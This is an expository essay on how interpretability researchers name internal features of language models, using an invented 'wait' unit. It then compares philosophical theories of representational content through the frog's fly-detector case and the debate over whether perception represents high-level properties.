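# What a neural network's internal features represent: choosing between minimal and deep descriptions

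## What it means to name a feature

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers that a trained neural network computes between input and output, and try to use them to explain the output. Much of this work involves picking out part of the network's internal activity and naming it. Researchers have reported curve detectors in image classifiers, and units for Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge in language models. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions one for unsafe code. Such a name is a claim about what the part represents, and a more cautious name would nearly always fit the same observations. The unit for unsafe code, for example, might respond only to a few function names that are common in such code. Philosophers of perception face the same problem when they ask whether a visual cell in the frog represents flies or just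 the small dark moving things it fires at, which are usually flies.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. These numbers are called activations, and each position in a list is called a neuron. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. It uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

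A single neuron is the obvious thing to name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the ideal case: a neuron that has a high value wherever the word "blue" appears and a value near zero elsewhere, and that affects blue-related output when someone changes it. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. One hypothesis to explain this is that networks store more items than they have neurons by giving each item a direction. A list of *d* activations is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of one and minus one part of another. How far the point lies along the direction measures how strongly the item is present. Barez and colleagues consider this picture a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

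Researchers train a probe to find a direction for a property they already have in mind. They collect texts with and without the property, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier, typically a weighted sum with a cut-off, that tells the two groups apart. The weights are the direction, which researchers name after the property they chose at the start.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the order is the reverse. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations *x* of the first as a sum of a few directions out of a large set:

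$$
\min\; \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}
$$

The encoder, in the middle, turns *x* into a longer list *z*, whose entries are the SAE's units. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each active unit's direction by that unit's activity and adds the results to give the reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the units' activities, averaged over a large body of text. A larger λ leaves more units at zero. Designers usually hold the decoder's directions to length one, because training could otherwise reduce the sum by shrinking all the activities and lengthening the directions to match, without leaving any more units at zero.

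The formula doesn't specify what any unit means. Training produces a few thousand or a few million numbered units, and someone then has to find out what each one represents, if anything. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the common procedure in *Position*. A language model receives texts on which the unit is highly active and texts on which it is not, and proposes a label for what the active ones share. A language model then marks which texts in a set fit the label, and the label's score is how well those marks match the unit's activity.

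### Vehicle and content

Writers on interpretability call such units, neurons and directions "features", but they also use the word for what these things respond to. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two founding papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that "Features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but they also describe features as directions in activation space.

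Researchers still use "feature" both for things inside a network and for patterns in its input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features, while *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes.

Williams's remedy is to distinguish the vehicle from the content, as philosophers do for any representation. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, and the content is what it represents, or is about. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that spring is coming, which is about spring coming. The simplest way to fix the vocabulary is to use "feature" only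 for the vehicle.

Finding which part of a network carries a given content, which an SAE can help with, is different from explaining what fixes the content of that part. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the second problem as what makes it the case that a state represents cats and not dogs or "cat-shaped things". A label is an answer to that second problem, and it can be wrong. Calling a unit "Unit 4,127" makes no claim about its content, but calling it "the reconsidering feature" makes a claim about when it is active and, on most accounts, about what the rest of the network does with it. Barez and colleagues include both in their definition, which requires a feature's activation to be predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. Peng and colleagues require only that a feature's values correspond to the presence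 or absence of a concept, so a label could be true by their definition and false by that of Barez and colleagues.

The label we give a feature also determines which of its activations count as errors. Suppose a feature is active at a token where nobody is reconsidering anything. If the feature represents reconsidering, the network has made an error, which philosophers call misrepresentation, but if it represents only the word at that token, there is no error. The same record of activity could come from a mediocre detector of reconsidering or an excellent detector of the word, and we can't tell from the record which it is. This matters for a proposal by Chalmers, who imagines connecting an SAE to a working model and logging the active features at each token, as a step towards a log of the model's thoughts. Each entry would be a label, so the log could be no more accurate than the labels.

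### One unit, four labels

Consider an invented case. Researchers train an SAE on a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they find a unit that is active at the word "wait" in worked solutions, as in "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 17 × 6 is 102." Elsewhere in those solutions it is silent. Four labels suggest themselves:

- **Word:** the word "wait".
- **Phrase:** a phrase that marks a change of mind, such as "wait", "hold on" or "actually".
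- **Passage:** text in which someone reconsiders, that is, goes back to an earlier step and puts it in question, in whatever words.
- **Process:** the model's own reconsidering, that is, a turn in the network's computation that reopens a result it had settled on.

The word label is minimal because it names only the input pattern to which the unit responds. A deep label names what the pattern is a sign of, and the process label is the deepest of the four. All four labels may well be true of the same tokens in the solutions where the researchers found the unit. If so, we cannot choose between them by examining those solutions.

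Research on actual models suggests how closely the four are correlated. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, gave models the opening steps of a solution, once correct and once with an arithmetic error, and checked whether a revision marker appeared in the next two sentences. In the final version of one model, "wait" followed 73.7% of the openings with an error and 25.4% of those without. The word is therefore good evidence of trouble in the text. It is less clearly good evidence of reconsidering, since a writer can also go back over a sound step, and Kou and colleagues say explicitly that they measured the word and not the reflection behind it. "Wait" is also not the only marker. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) counts "let me double-check" and "I might have made a mistake" among the phrases that signal self-reflection, and one of the models Kou and colleagues examined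 rarely writes "wait" and instead opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

Even when "wait" does introduce second thoughts, it has more than one function. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes the "wait" that comes before a model has reached its answer, which typically changes the direction of the reasoning, from the "wait" that comes afterwards and introduces a check or a restatement.

The gap between what a passage says and what the network does is the hardest to measure. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections in reasoning models reaffirm an answer the model has already given, which could mean that the network is not reconsidering when the text appears to. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the model's current answer from its activations. They found that backtracking and similar turns occur almost exclusively in responses where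 the probes show large shifts. This supports a link between text and process, but only at the level of whole responses, since a response with a large shift may also contain many uses of "wait" at which nothing shifted.

### Two senses of "deeper"

The four labels differ in depth in two ways. A label can name something farther back in the causal chain. The token in the input is proximal, or close to the detector, and whatever caused the token to be there is distal. A label can also name a richer property of something at the same distance. The word, phrase and passage labels differ in this second way. What a phrase is for is a richer property than which letters it has, and what a whole passage does is richer again, but all of these are properties of the text the model receives. The process label is more distal because it names something that produced the text.

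Naming a richer property and naming something farther back than the token are independent steps. For example, "somebody typed the letters w, a, i, t" names an event farther back than the token but is hardly richer than the word label. The two steps also need separate evidence. If a researcher shows that the unit responds to "hold on" as well as to "wait", that is evidence for a richer property, but not for any process behind the text.

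Williams defines content as something external to the model. Read strictly, this definition rules out the process label before anyone runs an experiment, because the model's own reconsidering happens inside it. That seems too strict. The distinction between vehicle and content only requires that the two be different things, and one part of a network can carry information about another, just as a car's fuel gauge indicates the level in its tank.

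### What each label predicts

The labels give the same predictions for the solutions in which the researchers found the unit. Their predictions differ for other inputs, and each label has at least one case where it is the only one that predicts activity.

| Case | Word | Phrase | Passage | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both trains wait nine minutes at the station", in a word problem | active | silent | silent | silent |
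| A phrasebook entry for "hold on" | silent | active | silent | silent |
| A textbook's "8 + 5 is 13, not 14 as written above" | silent | silent | active | silent |
| A student's "Wait, I dropped a minus sign", which the model only reads | active | active | active | silent |
| The computation turns to a new answer while the model's text runs on without comment | silent | silent | silent | active |

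In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), comparisons like these showed that a candidate reasoning feature tracked a "First, I need to" style of writing.

Some of these predictions are harder to check than others. A short program can find the word "wait", but a reader has to judge whether a passage reconsiders, and readers differ. In a blind audit of 60 sentences, Kou and colleagues had two language models and a panel of human experts decide which sentences revised an earlier step. The rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training according to the panel's labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to labels from one of the language models. Checking the process label requires an independent reading of the computation, such as Boppana and colleagues' probes, because there is no text to judge.

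The labels also imply different effects when someone changes the unit inside the running model. Suppose a researcher sets the unit to zero at "Wait" in the solution above, where 112 is corrected to 102. If the word label is correct, the change should disturb whatever depends on which word is there, such as copying, spelling or translating it. If the phrase label is correct, the sentence should continue less often with phrases like "that's not right". If the passage label is correct, the model should lose track of the retraction, and might give 112 when someone asks what the solution found. If the unit represents the model's own reconsidering, setting it to zero while the model works on a problem should make the model keep its first answers more often, even in solutions that never contain "Wait".

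Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, ran interventions of this type on real features. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that decomposes two models together, and selected from its 32,768 features the 50 that most raise the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lower it. Strengthening many of the promoting features soon produced strings of "wait wait wait", and pushing them the other way made the word disappear. Their best guess is that these features simply contribute to producing the word. Strengthening several of the suppressing features, however, led the model to start again from the beginning or to express uncertainty.

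That may be evidence for a deeper label. But Troitskii and colleagues also tested three of the suppressing features on 100 mathematics problems, of which the unmodified model got 81 right. The solutions were 21% to 39% longer at the median, and the scores were 79%, 81% and 84%. A feature that governs only how the model writes would give that result, but so would one that makes the model recheck its work and usually reach the same answer.

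## The frog's fly detector and the rules for fixing content

Even if we had a complete record of when a feature is active and what it affects in the rest of the network, to label the feature we would still need a rule for which of these facts fix its content. Philosophers have proposed several such rules for animal perception. They have tried most of them on the frog, because its visual signals are simple and it has an obvious use for them.

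### What Lettvin and colleagues recorded

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve of leopard frogs. Earlier physiologists had mainly tested such fibres by switching small spots of light on and off. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to show the frog a wider range of things, including things it would eat or flee from, so they used magnets to move objects around the inside of a grey metal hemisphere in front of its eye. They looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity in a fibre, and then for the aspect of it that mattered, so that they could vary everything else with little change in the response. Researchers now use a similar method to label SAE units from the texts that activate them most.

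Most of the fibres fell into four groups. One group responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. Philosophers have been most interested in the remaining group, which Lettvin and colleagues named "convexity detectors". Such a fibre responds when a small dark object enters its receptive field (the part of the scene to which the fibre is sensitive), and it keeps responding if the object stops there. When the receptive field was about 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8 degrees wide produced no response if it entered edge first, but a good response if it entered corner first. Jerky movement worked better than smooth movement, and objects lighter than the background had almost no effect. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a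 fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

Lettvin and colleagues use two names for these fibres. Their official policy was to name a fibre after the quality that excites it most, which gives "convexity detector". But at the end of the paper they admit that they were tempted to write "bug perceivers", and they ask whether one could better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug. This deeper label doesn't follow from their naming policy. It also depends on their view that the frog's vision is for catching food and evading predators.

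A frog will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and it will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move. Philosophers have simplified this into a standard example, in which any small, dark, moving thing switches on one internal signal and the signal makes the frog snap. They usually add that the frog eats only flies, which Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, concedes is false but convenient. The example also goes beyond the recordings by Lettvin and colleagues, who worked with frogs lying still on a cork platform and so never saw a fibre's activity lead to a snap.

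The four main candidates for what the signal represents are a shadow of a certain size crossing the retina, a small dark moving thing, a fly, and food. They differ in the same two ways as the labels for the "wait" unit. The shadow is more proximal than the fly, whereas being small and dark, being a fly and being food are all properties of the same thing at the same distance from the eye. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls uncertainty about the distance "horizontal" indeterminacy and uncertainty about the property "vertical". A theory leaves content indeterminate when all the facts it uses are compatible with more than one content.

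### Why correlation cannot choose

In the ponds where frogs evolved, the four candidates usually occurred together. A passing fly was small, dark and edible, and its shadow crossed the retina, so the signal correlated with all four.

The simplest rule is that a signal represents whatever causes it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory. Flies cause the frog's signal, so the signal represents flies. But small dark pellets dragged past the frog also cause the signal. By the same rule, the signal then means "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Anything else that causes the signal, such as a drifting seed, also becomes part of its content, so the signal can never misrepresent its cause. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. Many philosophers consider the possibility of error essential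 to representation, so they take the problem to refute the crude theory.

Counting only the strongest correlation would not save the theory, because it would rule out flies as well as pellets. The signal correlates more strongly with the shadow on the retina than with anything in the pond, and more strongly still with the activity of the cells just behind the retina. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez describes this as a slide towards ever lower contents, which end up too close to the nerve to be plausible.

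Another repair is to count only what causes the signal in good conditions, such as when the frog is healthy and in daylight. This would help with errors due to darkness or disease, but a pellet also triggers the signal in a healthy frog in daylight. Defining good conditions as those without pellets would assume that the content is "fly", which is what the repair was supposed to show.

### Dretske: what the signal has the function of indicating

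Fred Dretske's rule is that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. In this literature, a function is an effect that explains why natural selection, or in some cases learning, has preserved the thing that has it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is a function of the heart. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. Similarly, a signal could have the function of indicating flies and still occur when there is no fly, which would allow for error. Theories that derive content from functions in this way are called teleosemantic.

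To apply the rule to the frog, we first list what the signal indicated while natural selection was establishing the mechanism. We then keep an item only if the mechanism spread because it indicated that item, but this second step removes very little.

Martínez shows why with a calculation. He uses a weaker notion of indication than Dretske's, on which a signal indicates a property *F* if the signal is more likely when *F* is present, and this is no accident. We can then sort every occasion into hits (signal on, *F* present), misses (off, present), false alarms (on, absent) and correct rejections (off, absent). If *w* is the average effect of each kind of occasion on the animal's fitness, the contribution that indicating *F* makes to fitness is

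$$
\begin{aligned}
FC_F ={}& P(F)\,[\,w(\text{on}\mid F)\,P(\text{on}\mid F)+w(\text{off}\mid F)\,P(\text{off}\mid F)\,]\\
&+P(\neg F)\,[\,w(\text{on}\mid \neg F)\,P(\text{on}\mid \neg F)+w(\text{off}\mid \neg F)\,P(\text{off}\mid \neg F)\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

Martínez's example is an imaginary creature that eats peaches by grabbing whatever is orange and round, but the result also applies to frogs. In an invented record of 100 occasions, a small dark thing moves past on ten of them and the signal comes on. Eight of these things are flies, which each add 5 units of fitness, and two are seeds, which each subtract 1 unit because of wasted effort. On one of the other 90 occasions, a fly sits motionless nearby and the frog does not notice it.

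| | If *F* is "fly" | If *F* is "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8, worth 5 each | 10, worth 3.8 each on average |
| Misses | 1, worth 0 | none |
| False alarms | 2, worth −1 each | none |
| Correct rejections | 89, worth 0 | 90, worth 0 |
| Total fitness | 38 | 38 |

The contribution is 0.38 per occasion in both columns because they add up the same 100 occasions under different headings. The choice of content decides whether a snap at a seed counts as a false alarm or a hit, but it doesn't change how the snap affected the frog. So we can't tell from the mechanism's benefit to the frog which property it was indicating when it helped.

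Fodor had already made a similar objection in words. He argued that if flies and small dark moving things always occurred together, snapping at one was as good for the frog as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls through holes of decreasing size. The balls that reach the bottom are all small, and they all happen to be red. The toy has selected red balls, but it has selected *for* smallness, because the balls got through the holes due to their size, not their colour.

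Several defenders of teleosemantics have applied Sober's distinction to the frog, in an argument that Artiga reconstructs. If dark specks had not been flies, the frog's mechanism would never have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. So natural selection favoured detecting flies, and the dark speck was only the means. But the same reasoning also supports broader contents. If flies had not been nutritious, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was, so the content would be "food". Goode and Griffiths, who criticised the argument in the 1990s, add that if food had not increased fitness, selection would have favoured detecting whatever did. Every signal in every animal, including the frog's, would then represent "fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga thinks that both sides misapply the distinction.

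The distinction excludes mere side effects, such as the thump of the heart. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, none of the frog's candidates is a side effect. The mechanism responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which gave it nutrients, which helped it survive and reproduce. Every step helped cause the mechanism to be selected, so a rule that mentions only what the mechanism was selected for doing will pick out the whole chain.

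Dretske recognised a version of the problem. Some marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which align with the earth's field and lead them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. We could call this an error about where the oxygen-free water is, or say that the magnets correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured magnets that indicated the field, and in doing so favoured magnets that indicated oxygen-free water.

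Dretske replied by requiring learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same distal thing, there is no fixed list of proximal signs that its signal could represent instead, so the distal thing is the only stable candidate. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, which completes the list. The requirement also has the odd implication that if the frog's detector is innate and cannot acquire new triggers, its signal has no determinate content, and the same would hold for any innate perceptual system. Dretske later seems to have given up learning as a general requirement for content, which leaves innate detectors with the original problem.

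Dretske's strict definition of indication causes a separate difficulty. He requires that the probability of *F* be one when the signal is on, at least under certain background conditions. If an occasional seed triggered the mechanism while it was evolving, then by this definition it never indicated flies and could not have spread because it indicated them. A defender could exclude seeds from the background conditions, but would need a reason that does not already assume the signal represents flies.

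### Neander: what the visual system was selected to respond to

Karen Neander's theory picks out one step in the chain of causes. She looks at the producer, the process that switches the signal on, and asks which causes it was selected to respond to. The producer responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states her rule as two conditions, which we can apply to the frog in order.

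1. Find the properties that past frogs' visual systems were selected for responding to with the signal. Frog vision does respond to size, darkness and movement. It does not respond to nutritional value, since an edible and an inedible speck that look alike have the same effect on it. Natural selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so "food" drops out. "Fly" drops out for the same reason.
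2. If some of the remaining causes are steps on the way to others, keep the one to which the rest were a means. The visual system also responds to shadows on the retina, but selection favoured this because it was a means of responding to things in front of the frog. It did not favour responding to the things as a means of responding to shadows. So "shadow" drops out as well.

What remains is "something small, dark and moving". This is a minimal content that is nevertheless about the pond and not about the retina.

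Neander's rule counts a snap at a pellet as correct, but it still allows the frog to be wrong, which some early writers assumed was possible only if the content was "fly" or "food". Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand and even their own limbs. These are not small, dark specks, so the signal misrepresents them.

The second condition has attracted the most criticism. It lets us move from the shadow out to the dark thing because one was a means to the other, and the same reasoning seems to take us on to the food. Neander answers that the order of the conditions matters. The second chooses only among causes that have passed the first, and food never passed it. This is consistent, but it means that causal sensitivity sets the outer limit of content while what the sensitivity was for sets the inner limit, and Price and others have asked whether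 these two ideas fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter Schulte defends the combination as consistent but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and perhaps in real cases of smell, and he has proposed a modified version.

E. J. Green's objection concerns visual perception, which is closer to the frog's case. If a signal can represent only what causes it, a visual signal that seems to represent movement may instead represent an object in one place and then in the next. Neander's theory would also have to be extended to cover thoughts about tomorrow, since tomorrow has never caused anything. She offers the theory only for sensory and perceptual representations, so the need for this extension limits its scope but doesn't undermine its conclusion about the frog.

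### Millikan and Papineau: what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan starts instead with how a representation is used. In her theory, a producer makes the representation and a consumer uses it, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Diving in response to the splash has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. Millikan's theory therefore doesn't require Dretske's strict indication, only that the signal has been right often enough for its users to benefit.

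In the frog, the visual system is the producer of the signal, and the motor mechanisms that aim and shoot the tongue are its consumer. Millikan's rule starts with the consumer's function, which is presumably to provide the frog with food. We then look at the past occasions when the consumer did so and thereby helped such mechanisms to spread, and ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions to explain the success. It had to correspond to food at the place where the frog snapped. The signal therefore means "frog food here, now", and every snap at a pellet is an error.

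The rule appears to exclude the shadow, because shadows do not feed frogs. One might object that the shadow is also needed to explain the frog's success, since no frog has ever caught a fly that cast no shadow on its retina. Artiga answers on Millikan's behalf that we should take the presence of the signal as given and ask what else was needed. The shadow was needed only to produce the signal, so it does not count. We can also exclude oxygen and gravity as not specific to the signal, because the frog needs them just as much when the signal is off.

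Conditions that do belong to the prey are harder to exclude. A frog may die if it swallows an infected fly or snaps while a crow stands nearby. If content is whatever had to hold for success, the signal seems to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby", with endless further conditions. Millikan replies that the signal's producer could have the function of making so specific a signal only if something at the retina carried information about infection and crows, and nothing there does.

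This reply may not work. If most flies in the pond are healthy, a dark moving speck raises the probability of both food and healthy food, so the retina seems to carry information about both.

Paul Pietroski's objection uses an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation gives these colour-blind animals an inner state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection preserves the mutation for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a pack of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise, she says, no animal could represent something as food, since animals can't see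 that something is nutritious. Her position is consistent, but it allows an animal to represent things it can't tell apart from others.

David Papineau also looks at use, but he begins with desires. A desire represents the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, and a belief represents the condition under which the actions it leads to will satisfy the desires behind them. If I want food and a belief sends me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Papineau long doubted that the states of animals without beliefs and desires have determinate contents. But in 2016 he proposed a more general rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a signal represents the condition that ensures that the resulting behaviour fulfils its specific function. For the frog, that condition is presumably food within reach of its tongue.

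The weak point is the word "ensures". Food in the fridge does not guarantee that I will eat, since I may be wrong about where the fridge is. Papineau replies that we should apply the rule to whole sets of beliefs and then work out what each belief contributes. But even if all my beliefs are true, success depends on gravity, oxygen and other things I may have no beliefs about. It is unclear how he should amend the rule to leave them out.

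### Schulte's test

The arguments so far depend largely on intuitions about frogs, which are a poor guide. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte (2012) proposes instead to judge theories by whether the contents they assign fit our best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because the content it assigns, "frog food", leaves out properties the explanations need (being small, dark and moving) and includes one they don't need (being food).

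The 1959 results illustrate his point. A motionless fly is as nutritious as a moving one, so "food" does not help to explain why a frog starves among motionless flies. Nor does it explain why a dark square excites a fibre corner first but not edge first. There is also a more general consideration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Neander and Schulte. Mainstream theories of vision hold that the visual system represents the surface features of objects before any deeper properties that matter for survival, whereas Millikan's frog represents the deeper property and no surface features at all. (Whether perception ever gets beyond surface features is a further dispute.)

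For the frog, Schulte's test favours the minimal content, though a defender of Millikan can question what the explanations are for. Carolyn Price holds that we ascribe contents to make behaviour reasonable, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. A biologist explaining why snapping keeps frogs alive does have to mention food, but can do so by noting that most small dark moving things in the pond are edible, without making food the content of the signal.

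### Martínez and Artiga: one content from many candidates

Rules that fix content by causes tend to assign contents closer and closer to the retina, while rules based on benefits tend to move outwards, through "nutritious fly" and "nutritious fly far from predators" to "something good for the frog". Martínez concludes that it is a mistake to pick one of these candidates, and proposes constructing the content out of them. His rule is to collect the properties the mechanism relied on while it was spreading through the population, then find the natural kind that holds them together. Such a kind is called a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that regularly occur together because some underlying process keeps them together. Being small, dark, mobile and nutritious go together in the pond because flies develop that way, so the signal in the philosophers' frog presumably means "fly".

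This gives a different pattern of errors from Millikan's. Lettvin and colleagues mention that a bit of dangled meat will fool a frog. A frog that takes the meat is right if the signal means "food" and wrong if it means "fly". A possible difficulty is that frogs eat worms as well as insects, and it is not clear that any single kind narrower than "small animal" includes everything that fed their ancestors.

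Artiga accepts that Millikan's appeal to the consumer settles how far along the causal chain the represented thing lies, but not which property of the prey the signal represents. In his example, a dragonfly has neurons that respond only to small targets moving in a particular direction and that guide it to its prey successfully about 95% of the time. Past catches were successful partly because the prey was nutritious, small enough and not poisonous, so all three properties belong in an explanation of the consumer's success. Nicholas Agar would combine several such properties and say that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Artiga objects that this replaces an indeterminate content with an implausible one, since there is just as much reason to include "not poisonous" and "fitness-enhancing". He wants a theory that yields a single content that scientists and ordinary people could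 recognise, and he develops an explanation-based version of teleosemantics that combines Millikan's use of consumers with Martínez's attempt to narrow down the properties. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, sees no problem in leaving the frog's content indeterminate.

The rules disagree about the frog because they consult different facts, and each verdict brings its own standard of error.

| Rule | Facts consulted | Verdict on the frog | What counts as error |
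|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Whatever switches the signal on | "Fly or pellet or seed …" | Nothing |
| Dretske | What the signal indicated while selection or learning established it | Several contents remain | Depends on which of them we choose |
| Neander | What the visual system was selected for responding to | Small, dark, moving thing | A response to a hand or a limb, but not to a pellet |
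| Millikan | What explains the consumer's past successes | Frog food | A response to a pellet, but not to a bit of meat |
| Papineau (2016) | What ensures that the behaviour fulfils its specific function | Food within reach | A response to anything that cannot feed the frog |
| Martínez | The kind that unites the properties on which the mechanism relied | Fly, if frogs eat only flies | A response to a pellet or a bit of meat |

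## Whether perception represents more than shapes and colours

A forester can tell at a glance that a tree is a pine. Philosophers of perception disagree about whether she sees that it is a pine, or sees only its shape, colour and texture and judges from these that it is. On the sparse view, vision represents only low-level properties such as colour, shape, texture and motion. On the rich view, it also represents some high-level properties. *Perceptual Content, Phenomenal Contrasts and Externalism* lists many that philosophers have proposed, including being a tiger, being in pain, causing something to flee, being edible and being cruel.

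In this debate, an experience represents a property if it is accurate only when something has that property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* explains. Suppose the forester mistakes a realistic plastic pine for a real one. On the rich view, her visual experience may itself misrepresent the tree. On the sparse view, the experience can be entirely accurate, because the object does have the shape and colour she sees, and only her judgement is wrong.

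This dispute differs from the one about the frog, though both concern properties of one object at one distance. "Small, dark, moving thing" and "fly" were competing accounts of what a single signal represents, whereas rich theorists accept that vision represents the tree's shape and colour ("tall, green and conical") and claim that it also represents the tree's kind ("pine").

Both sides also agree that the forester represents the tree as a pine somewhere in her mind, since she believes that it is one. They disagree about whether she does so in perception or only in thought. A rule for determining what a brain state represents would not settle this, because we could be certain that some state of her brain represents pines and still not know whether that state belongs to vision.

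### The novice and the expert

The best-known argument for the rich view comes from the philosopher Susanna Siegel. She compares two people looking at the same stretch of forest in the same light. They are as alike as possible, except that one knows nothing about trees and the other has learned to recognise different kinds. The argument has three steps:

1. The forest looks different to the expert. In philosophers' terms, the two experiences differ in phenomenal character, or what it is like to have them.
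2. The shapes, colours and arrangement of the trees look the same to both people.
3. The best explanation of the difference is therefore that the expert's experience represents some of the trees as pines.

Philosophers call this the method of phenomenal contrast. A sparse theorist can reject the second step and say that the expert sees the shapes of the needles and branches in more detail than the novice. Block's *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science* describes an experiment that makes this plausible. Mary Peterson and colleagues showed people a picture in which the border between black and white areas traced the outline of a standing woman on the white side. The black area was small, closed, convex and symmetric, which normally leads people to see an area as an object and its surroundings as background. Yet people were more likely to see the white area as the object when the picture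 was upright than when it was upside down, presumably because upright women are more familiar. The background at a border seems to have no shape of its own, so familiarity changed which shapes people saw. Learning about pines could do the same, and the forest would then look different to the expert even if her vision represented only shapes and colours.

A sparse theorist can also accept the second step and reject the third. The expert may attend to different parts of the scene, or the difference may lie in a thought or a feeling of recognition that accompanies what she sees. *Perceptual Content, Phenomenal Contrasts and Externalism* reports two further doubts. Koksvik argues that the stream of consciousness is so complex and changes so quickly that any two moments differ in too many ways for us to single out one explanation. Fürst, writing about a similar debate over conscious thought, argues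 that people's descriptions of such contrasts depend on the theory of consciousness they already hold.

The paper sets these doubts aside and finds another limit to the method, based on Hilary Putnam's view that what a mental state represents depends partly on the person's surroundings. In an imagined case, the trees on another planet look exactly like pines but belong to an unrelated species. An expert who grew up there would presumably have the same kind of experience as our expert, but she has never encountered a pine, so her experience cannot represent one. We must then either explain the contrast by a content that both experts share, which can't be "pine", or accept that things outside a person's body help determine what her experience is like.

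The method gives us no test for a neural network, because its evidence is a difference in how things look to someone. We could train an image classifier to distinguish tree species and compare its activations before and after. They would differ, but no sparse theorist denies that the expert's brain also differs from the novice's. The comparison wouldn't show whether the new activations represented pines or finer details of needles. Siegel tries to decide between these in the human case by asking how the forest looks. To do the same for the classifier, we would first have to establish that the forest looks some way to it.

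### Adaptation to faces

Block thinks that only experiments can decide what vision represents. He asks how we could distinguish a visual state that represents a face from one that represents a cluster of shapes typical of faces, given that faces and such clusters are closely correlated. When pictures of faces or scenes follow one another at six a second, people perceive them moderately well, and at twelve a second they do better than chance. At that speed background knowledge has little time to influence perception, so people must be relying on low-level properties. Block infers that every face we can recognise as a face has some cluster of these properties. This is the same problem as with the frog, since anything that responds to the cluster will also respond to faces.

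Block's evidence comes from adaptation, in which prolonged exposure to something makes the visual system less sensitive to it and shifts what we perceive next. After we stare at a waterfall, stationary things appear to move upwards. Block describes a similar effect with a photograph of a face whose expression is ambiguous between fear and anger. The face looks angry to people who have just stared at a fearful face for a minute, and fearful to people who have stared at an angry one. This gives some reason to think that the visual system has states that represent facial expressions. The effect weakens but persists when experimenters change the low-level properties of the faces and keep the expressions the same.

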